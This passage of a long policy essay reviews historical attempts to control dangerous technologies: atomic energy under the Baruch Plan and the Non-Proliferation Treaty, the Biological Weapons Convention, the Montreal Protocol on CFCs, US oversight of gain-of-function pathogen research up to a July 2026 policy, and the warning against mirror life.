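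Bohr left the meeting thinking he had made an impression on Roosevelt. A month later Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a secret note on "tube alloys", the British code name for the project. In that note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected the idea of telling the world about the project and seeking an agreement on its control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Vannevar Bush and General Leslie Groves, who knew Bohr better, saw little danger of a leak, according to *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

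Telling Joseph Stalin that the project existed would have revealed little, since his spies had reported on the British work in 1941, and it is doubtful that telling him would have achieved much. But secrecy also stopped American officials from preparing a policy of their own. Few of them knew about the note, and after Roosevelt died the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a copy, according to the editors' notes to Churchill's *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Serious work on international control began only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 made the weapon public.

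Bush had more success than Bohr because he already worked in the government and offered a plan. In November 1945 he proposed that countries share basic science and then open their facilities to inspection, after which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. When it did not, he adopted a version of Bush's plan. In December Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

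### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

Byrnes now needed a detailed proposal. He appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which hired five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity and development agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its main technical guide. The consultants spent seven weeks on the problem. They first tried to design an inspection system but gave up on it.

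Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, opposed letting each country run its own uranium plants on condition that it made no bombs. They argued that the steps towards a power station and a bomb are largely the same, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant was for. One plant for separating uranium-235 would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research would not recognise a new method. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a motive to cheat first.

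The consultants decided that no country should carry out the dangerous steps at all. An international Atomic Development Authority would:

- own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and do the mining and refining;
- run every plant that separated uranium-235 or made plutonium;
- carry out all research on atomic explosives, so that nobody knew more about them than it did;
- lease fuel to countries for research and power reactors, which it would license and inspect lightly.

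This made the inspectors' task much simpler. If they found anyone else mining uranium, they would not need to ask why, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If the Authority suspected a hidden plant, it might take its reasons to an international court, which could ask the country to let the inspectors in but could not order it to.

A government could still send soldiers to seize the Authority's plants on its territory. To make this less tempting, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that others would have some too. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) reports that the consultants expected a country to need about a year after a seizure to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to respond, by war if necessary. The plan's value therefore depended mainly on how much warning it gave.

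The plan had technical weaknesses. The leased fuel was to be "denatured", or mixed with other isotopes that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse this with enough effort, but Groves and some scientists thought doing so was impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that history has not supported the idea. Uranium was also more common than people believed in 1946. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that controlling every mine was no longer workable by the 1950s.

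The consultants let the government decide when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that if a capable country needed five years to build a bomb, disclosing the information required for the negotiations might shorten that time by as much as a year.

### Baruch, the veto and the collapse

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he thought a warning without a punishment was worth little. He presented his own version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later.

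| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steps | Authority takes control of raw materials; date for ending US bomb-making left open | Survey of uranium resources, including Soviet ones; US keeps its bombs until control is working | Ban on atomic weapons, with existing ones destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns them | Authority owns or manages them, but private firms may mine and refine | Countries keep them |
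| Punishment | Left open | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | Abolished for atomic violations | Kept |

The veto lets any of the Security Council's five permanent members block its decisions. Baruch argued that a country that violated the treaty must not be able to protect itself with the veto, and that debate would waste precious time. Acheson and others replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could go to war with it whatever the Council decided. Baruch's demand to remove the veto in such cases therefore had little practical value, and the Soviet government could reject it as an attack on the United Nations.

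The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards: American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before he decided whether to continue. The order Gromyko proposed was equally one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were making them.

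American officials had only a vague idea of what they would be giving up. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a January 1946 war plan that assumed the United States had 196 bombs, when it had about seven.

The commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Wu and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* place it in the commission.) The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. The commission declared an impasse in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test. Judged by their effect, the negotiations were token, since the United States and the Soviet Union had continued their weapons programmes throughout.

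### Was a deal possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe find that the shock of the atomic bomb led officials to consider proposals they would normally have thought naive. Some supporters were sincere. Others, whose support soon disappeared, wanted a deal only if it required no real concession from the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes to produce the failure.

The plan failed partly because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Any negotiator would have found this problem hard to remove. Stalin had in any case ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build his own weapon. American officials expected to keep their monopoly for many years, and Groves compared Soviet industry to an ox-cart and American industry to a car. People who believed this had little reason to make concessions for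 an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer policymaking would not have saved the plan, and that only a much bigger change would have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a world in which the two sides were equally strong.

Others have seen missed chances. Wu discusses the argument that Stalin might have accepted some foreign inspectors if the West had recognised his control of Eastern Europe. She also points to a 1947 Soviet amendment that would have let the control agency make some decisions by majority vote, which could have moved the debate away from the veto. Wu faults Baruch for not exploring it, although by her own account he had resigned by then. Oppenheimer complained that the United States relied on UN meetings and never raised the matter with Soviet leaders at the highest level.

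Stalin's files partly support these critics. In November 1946 he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But a scientific adviser had just warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, so the change may have been meant to improve appearances. The Wilson Center finds no sign in the documents that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

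Zaidi and Dafoe are therefore probably right about any plan that required the Soviet Union to stop. A smaller agreement, such as a limit on the number of weapons or on tests, is harder to rule out, because the negotiators argued almost entirely about complete schemes.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much weaker international body, which became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. It checks that countries are not diverting civilian material to weapons, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It does not own the world's uranium or run its dangerous plants. The treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, but they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material,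 in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

The inspections work like an audit. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras, then compare what they find with the country's accounts. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so they need to notice if that much goes missing.

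Auditing declared material does not reveal undeclared plants. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an agreement that gives it access to more places, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

In 1963 President John Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2025 nine countries had them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many countries had no strong wish for a bomb or relied on American protection, so the treaty does not deserve all the credit for the low number. But it did make it easier for a country to show its neighbours that it was not building a bomb. South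 Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and inspectors then checked its records and material.

According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the same power. It also helped that they were asking others to make the sacrifice, since neither had to give up a weapon or admit inspectors to its bomb factories. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, observes that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof.

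### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or natural toxins to cause disease. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War, but in November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence.

His reasons were mainly military. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while germs act slowly and may infect the side that uses them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, added that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mostly benefit countries that could not afford nuclear ones. It was therefore in America's interest for nobody to develop it. On this reasoning the United States lost little by acting alone, and it did not wait for a treaty.

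The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its members may not develop, make or stockpile biological agents except in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted these terms partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value and partly because they saw no practical way to verify a ban. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters, and a small sample can grow into a large stock within weeks.

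The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Within about two years of signing, it created a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, an explanation Meselson at first found plausible. He later led a team to the city, and in 1994 they published a map showing that, on one particular day, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that it had existed.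 Other governments had relied on an accident and a defector for information that an inspectorate might have given them.

From 1995, diplomats in Geneva tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft would have required countries to declare the laboratories most relevant to the treaty, accept visits to them, and submit to investigation if another member accused them of a violation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but would see the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The talks ended that year.

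Experience in Russia partly supports each side. British and American experts who visited Biopreparat sites in 1991 saw a chamber for testing explosives, which is hard to explain in a civilian institute, but their hosts denied everything, so the visits raised suspicion without proving anything. But a programme that size would have been much harder to hide for nearly twenty years if foreigners had been able to visit, though a small one might well have escaped notice.

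The Biological Weapons Convention was clearly token for the Soviet Union, whose scientists made more weapons after the treaty than before. In the United States, the important change came three years before the treaty, when Nixon renounced biological weapons. Judging by these two countries, the treaty had little effect.

The argument for the treaty is that it set a norm that governments at least have to pretend to follow. No member has since claimed a right to have biological weapons. The Soviet government had to hide its work behind a civilian front, and when Pasechnik exposed it, Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow keep its promise. Under that pressure Yeltsin ordered the programme to end, although Russia never opened its military laboratories. These effects are real but modest. Most governments did not want such weapons anyway, and Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified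 the treaty, produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1980s. The norm could do little to uncover the Soviet programme, and probably helped most after Pasechnik had exposed it.

### The ozone layer: a new danger from an old product

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal when companies began selling them in the 1930s, because they do not burn and are not poisonous. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that such stable chemicals would survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. There, strong sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. When a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, a second reaction frees the atom to destroy another, so a single atom can destroy perhaps 100,000 ozone molecules.

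Before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, many Americans stopped buying spray cans that used CFCs, and in 1978 the government banned most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because other gases and simple pumps worked just as well. The European Community, which had large producers of its own, made a smaller cut. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production had returned to about its earlier peak.

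In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna, promising to cooperate on research but accepting no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. The discovery of this "ozone hole" drew attention to the problem, although scientists had not yet established its cause when governments met in Montreal in September 1987.

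Under the Montreal Protocol, members agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Three other features made it much stronger than this target suggests:

- **Trade measures.** Members could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed outside, and later could not buy products that contained them. A country that exported refrigerators had good reason to join, and a producer could not escape the rules by moving abroad.
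- **A fund.** Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out until 1990, when richer members agreed to pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Both then joined.
- **Scheduled revisions.** Expert panels report at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote, which binds everyone without a new treaty.

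The Montreal Protocol's procedure for revising its limits soon proved useful. In 1990 the members replaced the planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. NIH's 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines had been much harder to change because they included no such procedure.

Every country in the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the controlled chemicals. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

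Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air, without needing permission to enter a factory. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The protocol passes all four tests and, unusually, there is also good evidence that the risk fell.

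### How much depended on substitutes and few producers

Sceptics can reply that ozone depletion was an easy problem. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. Rich countries used most of them. The United States also stood to gain even if it acted alone, because its environmental agency expected uncontrolled CFCs to cause millions of additional skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075.

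The substitutes were less ready than this account implies. DuPont had cut back its search for them around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it told officials that it could have alternatives within about five years if the market justified the expense, and it endorsed international limits. Electronics manufacturers had insisted that they needed CFCs to clean circuit boards, but many of them soon found cheaper methods, including water. In these cases, companies found substitutes largely because they expected regulation.

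The small number of CFC producers probably mattered more. Governments could negotiate with people who knew what was technically possible, and a company selling the replacements would profit from a ban on CFCs. If thousands of small firms had been making CFCs, the trade measures would have been much harder to enforce.

### Ownership, inspection or trade penalties

| Method | What it needs | Sign that it is failing |
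|---|---|---|
| International ownership | A scarce material, and rivals who will let foreigners run plants on their soil | Each side wants the other to give something up first |
| Inspection | Quantities that inspectors can measure, and access to undeclared sites | Inspectors see only what their hosts have declared |
| Trade penalties | Members who control most of the market, and goods that customs officers can identify | Large producers stay outside, or smuggling grows |

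International ownership gives the clearest warning of a violation but requires the largest concessions from rival governments, and none has accepted it for atomic weapons. Inspection is a reasonable second choice when a dangerous quantity of material is large enough that its loss would be noticed. It therefore suits plutonium much better than bacteria, which is one reason the IAEA's methods would not transfer easily to biological weapons. Trade penalties work when countries want to buy or sell the product. They would have had little effect on Stalin, because he was not building atomic bombs to sell.

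Choosing when to negotiate is harder. Baruch was negotiating while the United States still had a monopoly, so any agreement required the United States to give up its lead and the Soviet Union to accept never having caught up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came after the two countries were roughly equal, when they could look for terms that suited both. But arsenals grew in the meantime, from fewer than 20 atomic bombs worldwide in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

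Several American generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured using the American monopoly on atomic bombs to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had its own. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that this would have worked, since the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where the Soviet plants were. It would probably also have started a general war in Europe.

A country that is ahead can also give up a weapon on its own, as the United States did under Nixon. This is quick, and it makes sense if the weapon is of little use to its owner, but it leaves the country with less to trade. By the time diplomats were drafting the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States had already renounced its biological weapons and could not offer to do so in exchange for Soviet inspections.

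Anyone drafting a proposal while rivals are still behind should ask, for each stage, what each side would have lost if the talks collapsed then. Wallace did this for Baruch's plan in July 1946 and found that the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets while the United States still had its bombs.

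## Keeping oversight effective after attention fades: research on dangerous pathogens

Officials can lose interest in a danger long before it passes. Within about two years, the committee that Cambridge set up in 1977 to oversee recombinant DNA research had too few members to function. The US government's oversight of research on dangerous pathogens has lasted much longer, but it has repeatedly become inactive until an accident or a public dispute revived it.

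### The anthrax letters and the advisory board

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an Army laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

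The letters made officials worry about what biologists might publish. Earlier that year an Australian team had reported accidentally making a mouse virus much deadlier. In 2003 a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink recommended that reviewers examine seven kinds of worrying experiments before scientists began them. It also proposed a national board to advise the government.

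The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The board had up to 25 voting members and could only give advice, and NIH ran its office. In 2005 the health secretary asked the board about a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, days before *Science* was due to print it. The members approved publication.

In 2007 the board proposed a general system for spotting dual-use research early. The government did not adopt one until March 2012, when the board was involved in a much more public dispute.

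### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered it so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic by itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, these two projects made the term "gain of function" common in policy debates.

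NIH had funded both without any special review of the danger. Officials consulted the board only after the teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The next month, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on such experiments, which they later extended to a year.

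In March 2012 the board reversed itself. After a two-day closed meeting, its members voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers made the danger look smaller, since ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. Officials also had not found a practical way to give the withheld details only to scientists who needed them. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the meeting's organisers had favoured speakers who wanted publication.

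The new information gave the members a defensible reason to change their minds, so the reversal does not prove that anyone pressured them. But they had been asked much too late. With the experiments finished and the results already circulating among specialists, they could only suppress the science or accept it. A review before NIH awarded the grants could have changed the experiments.

### The pause of 2014

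The board then went nearly two years without meeting. In July 2014 NIH told eleven of its 23 members that their service was over.

That summer the public learned of three lapses at government laboratories. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have come into contact with live anthrax. The CDC had also sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus. None of the lapses involved gain-of-function research, but they drew attention to laboratory safety in general. Critics of the H5N1 experiments had already been asking for a halt to them.

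In October 2014 the White House paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. This stopped 21 projects, although NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause shows how much leverage a funder has when it chooses to use it. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that NIH also added an extra layer of review for the riskiest proposals.

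### Three referrals in five years

Under the 2017 framework, a proposal went through four steps:

1. A scientist applied to an agency such as NIH, and outside experts judged the proposal's scientific merit.
2. If the agency was considering funding it, its staff asked whether the work was likely to involve an enhanced pathogen that could both spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill.
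3. If they thought so, they referred it to HHS, where a panel of federal officials weighed the risks and benefits.
4. The agency considered the panel's advice and made its own decision.

By GAO's audit of January 2023, the panel had completed only three such reviews, or about one every twenty months. It had reviewed every proposal that agencies referred to it, but that doesn't show that oversight was working, because nobody counted how many proposals the agencies should have referred.

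Two other episodes give a rough idea of how many projects a broader rule would have caught.

| Rule | What it covered | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014–2017 | Influenza, SARS and MERS | 21 stopped, ten later exempted |
| HHS framework, December 2017 to January 2023 | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Three referred and reviewed |
| Executive order, 2025 | Almost any agent that research might make more dangerous | 40 suspended |

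The three referrals amount to 14% of the projects stopped in 2014, or 27% of the eleven that NIH did not exempt. These figures suggest that the framework caught much less than the pause had, but they are not true referral rates, because the two policies used different definitions and some scientists may have given up such work during the pause.

A risky project could miss review in several ways:

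- The agency's staff could decide that it fell outside the definition, in which case HHS never saw it.
- It could count as disease surveillance or vaccine development, parts of which the framework exempted.
- The dangerous result could come as a surprise after the grant had begun.
- The money could come from a company, a university or another federal department.

A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, shows how the first and third can combine. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the funding pause covered the plans and accepted that it did not. As a precaution, they told EcoHealth to stop and notify them if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In a later experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original.

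NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately, while EcoHealth said it had already done so in a progress report. The HHS inspector general found that EcoHealth's next report arrived nearly two years late and that NIH was slow to follow up. NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too different from the Covid-19 virus to have been its source. Even so, the agency had attached a sensible condition to the grant and then failed to check whether EcoHealth met it.

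In 2022 Boston University scientists combined parts of two Covid-19 strains without asking NIH, because the university believed it had paid for the experiment itself. The work had only local approval, from the university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission.

Outsiders could hardly judge the three reviews that took place. HHS did not name the members of its panel or publish their assessments. The public learned from a journalist at *Science* in 2019 that the panel had cleared new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. HHS had some reason for discretion, since grant applications contain unpublished ideas, but that does not explain why it concealed the reviewers' names. GAO asked the department to disclose more about its process and to define which proposals agencies should refer for review.

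### The 2024 policy that hardly took effect

In early 2023 the biosecurity board recommended covering more pathogens and removing the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. The White House issued a new policy in May 2024. It required scientists to identify risky work, their institutions to check it, and then the funding agency to review it. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review and places heavy burdens on institutions. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, which gave institutions a year to prepare.

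On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for another policy within 120 days. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's instructions for applying the 2024 policy and announced that it would accept no new applications for such research.

The order came after years of argument about whether the Covid-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory. Many scientists think the evidence points to spread from animals instead, but the argument had drawn far more political attention to gain-of-function research than the H5N1 papers did.

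In June NIH told grant holders to review their own projects. According to the agency's notice, which the University of Maine quotes, NIH would terminate dangerous gain-of-function work that was in countries of concern or lacked adequate oversight, and suspend other dangerous gain-of-function work. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

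The replacement policy was due in early September 2025, but the White House did not approve it until 20 July 2026. Gerald Parker, who had led the drafting of the order, left the White House in the summer of 2025. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, suggested that staff changes might explain the delay. That is plausible, because a new rule often depends on one official who pushes for it. During the delay, a suspension meant to last a few months took the place of a permanent policy.

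### The policy of July 2026

The administration published the policy on 28 July. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of doing any of seven things:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
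- making it more stable or better at spreading;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The ban applies only if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A scientist could therefore change which species a harmless virus infects without breaking the rule. The policy also has a lesser category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund research in this category if a review finds that it does not meet the full definition.

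Suppose a scientist wants to study how a flu virus might escape a vaccine. Before applying for a grant, she must state in writing whether the work could fall into either category. If she thinks it might, she and a committee at her university write a preliminary analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding her, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work outside the ban. A new independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. If she later gets a result that may cross the line, she must stop work at once and tell her funder within 24 hours.

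| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies risky work | Funding agency | Scientist and institution, with checks by the funding agency |
| Who reviews it | Unnamed panel at HHS | One independent body for all agencies, with named members |
| Result of review | Advice to the agency | Advice to the agency, which may not fund banned work |
| Checks on work nobody flagged | None required | Body may audit up to 25% of negative statements each year |
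| Penalties | Ordinary grant sanctions | Loss of current funding and up to five years' exclusion |
| Research without federal money | Not covered | Reportable if the institution receives federal life-science funds |

The audits could fix the framework's worst weakness, because they let the reviewers look for projects that nobody referred to them. If the body audited the full 25% at random, a scientist who filed one false statement a year would have about a 58% chance of at least one audit in three years (1 − 0.75^3). But the policy says only that the body "may" audit, so it could audit nobody. The funding agencies set up the body, and it still only makes recommendations, so its independence will depend heavily on who they appoint.

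The policy cannot ban work at a company that takes no federal money, but it encourages such companies to adopt similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require Congress to pass a law.

### What scientists made of it

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist, presented the ban as the first explicit one of its kind and promised strong enforcement. He argued in a newspaper article that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

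Some scientists who had wanted stricter controls were much less pleased. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has advocated them for years, said the policy could be applied in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, *Science*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research of every kind.

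The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards but said the government should invest in safe facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

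Lipsitch's complaint seems the most telling. The policy states that the riskiest research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote tells readers to weigh its potential contribution to vaccines and treatments against the harm. Two reasonable officials could reach opposite decisions about the same flu project and both cite the policy. With five years' funding at stake, cautious scientists will probably avoid any research that might be prohibited, including useful work, while careless ones may state that the rules do not apply to theirs.

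Much therefore depends on the agencies' guidance, for which the policy gives two deadlines. One passage allows 180 days, until January 2027, while another requires guidance for institutions within 120 days, by 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) committed the agency to the earlier date and said that suspended projects would stay paused until the guidance and the review body were in place.

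NIH had apparently not published the guidance by early December, though on 13 November it issued instructions on another biosecurity rule, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still told institutions to watch for the guidance. Some of the 40 projects have now been idle for about a year and a half, and no one has decided whether they are dangerous.

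NIH is also rewriting the guidelines that its advisory committee first drafted for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and requires less paperwork for low-risk work. This is a sensible way to keep old rules useful, although universities will have to adapt to two major changes at once.

### Mirror life: a warning before the danger exists

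Many molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life almost always uses only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be a living cell made entirely of reversed molecules.

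In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists also published a technical report of about 300 pages and estimated that such a cell was at least a decade away.

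They asked scientists not to create mirror organisms and funders not to pay for attempts, but they wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue. Such molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some of the authors had a stake in the research they wanted to stop, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

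Scientists met to discuss the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester that September. They found it easier to agree that nobody should build a living mirror cell than to decide which earlier steps to avoid. The hardest case was the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It would help drug developers make mirror molecules cheaply but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China works on mirror-image molecules, argued that a mirror organism was too remote a prospect to justify restricting this research.

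By September 2026 no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, according to 虎嗅网. The clearest official action was the American policy of July 2026, which bars federal funding for such work. A footnote adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the policy's ban on making agents more harmful. It probably helped that the scientists had a finished proposal ready when the White House needed a list of research to stop.

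The ban has changed little so far, because the scientists best placed to do the work had already stopped. It could matter more later, when a mirror cell is closer and someone new wants to make one. Restraint is also easy now, because there is no industry to close and there are no products to withdraw, so governments have avoided the worst of Collingridge's dilemma. But the American rule does not bind private laboratories that receive no federal money, and has no force in other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not making one out of curiosity.

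### Signs that oversight is decaying

A fall in referrals can mean that scientists have stopped proposing dangerous work, so it should prompt a check rather than an accusation. Someone outside the funding agency can take a random sample of the proposals that nobody referred and ask specialists whether they would have sent any of them for review. If the agency refuses to allow this, or has never kept a list of such proposals, the low number is not evidence of safety.

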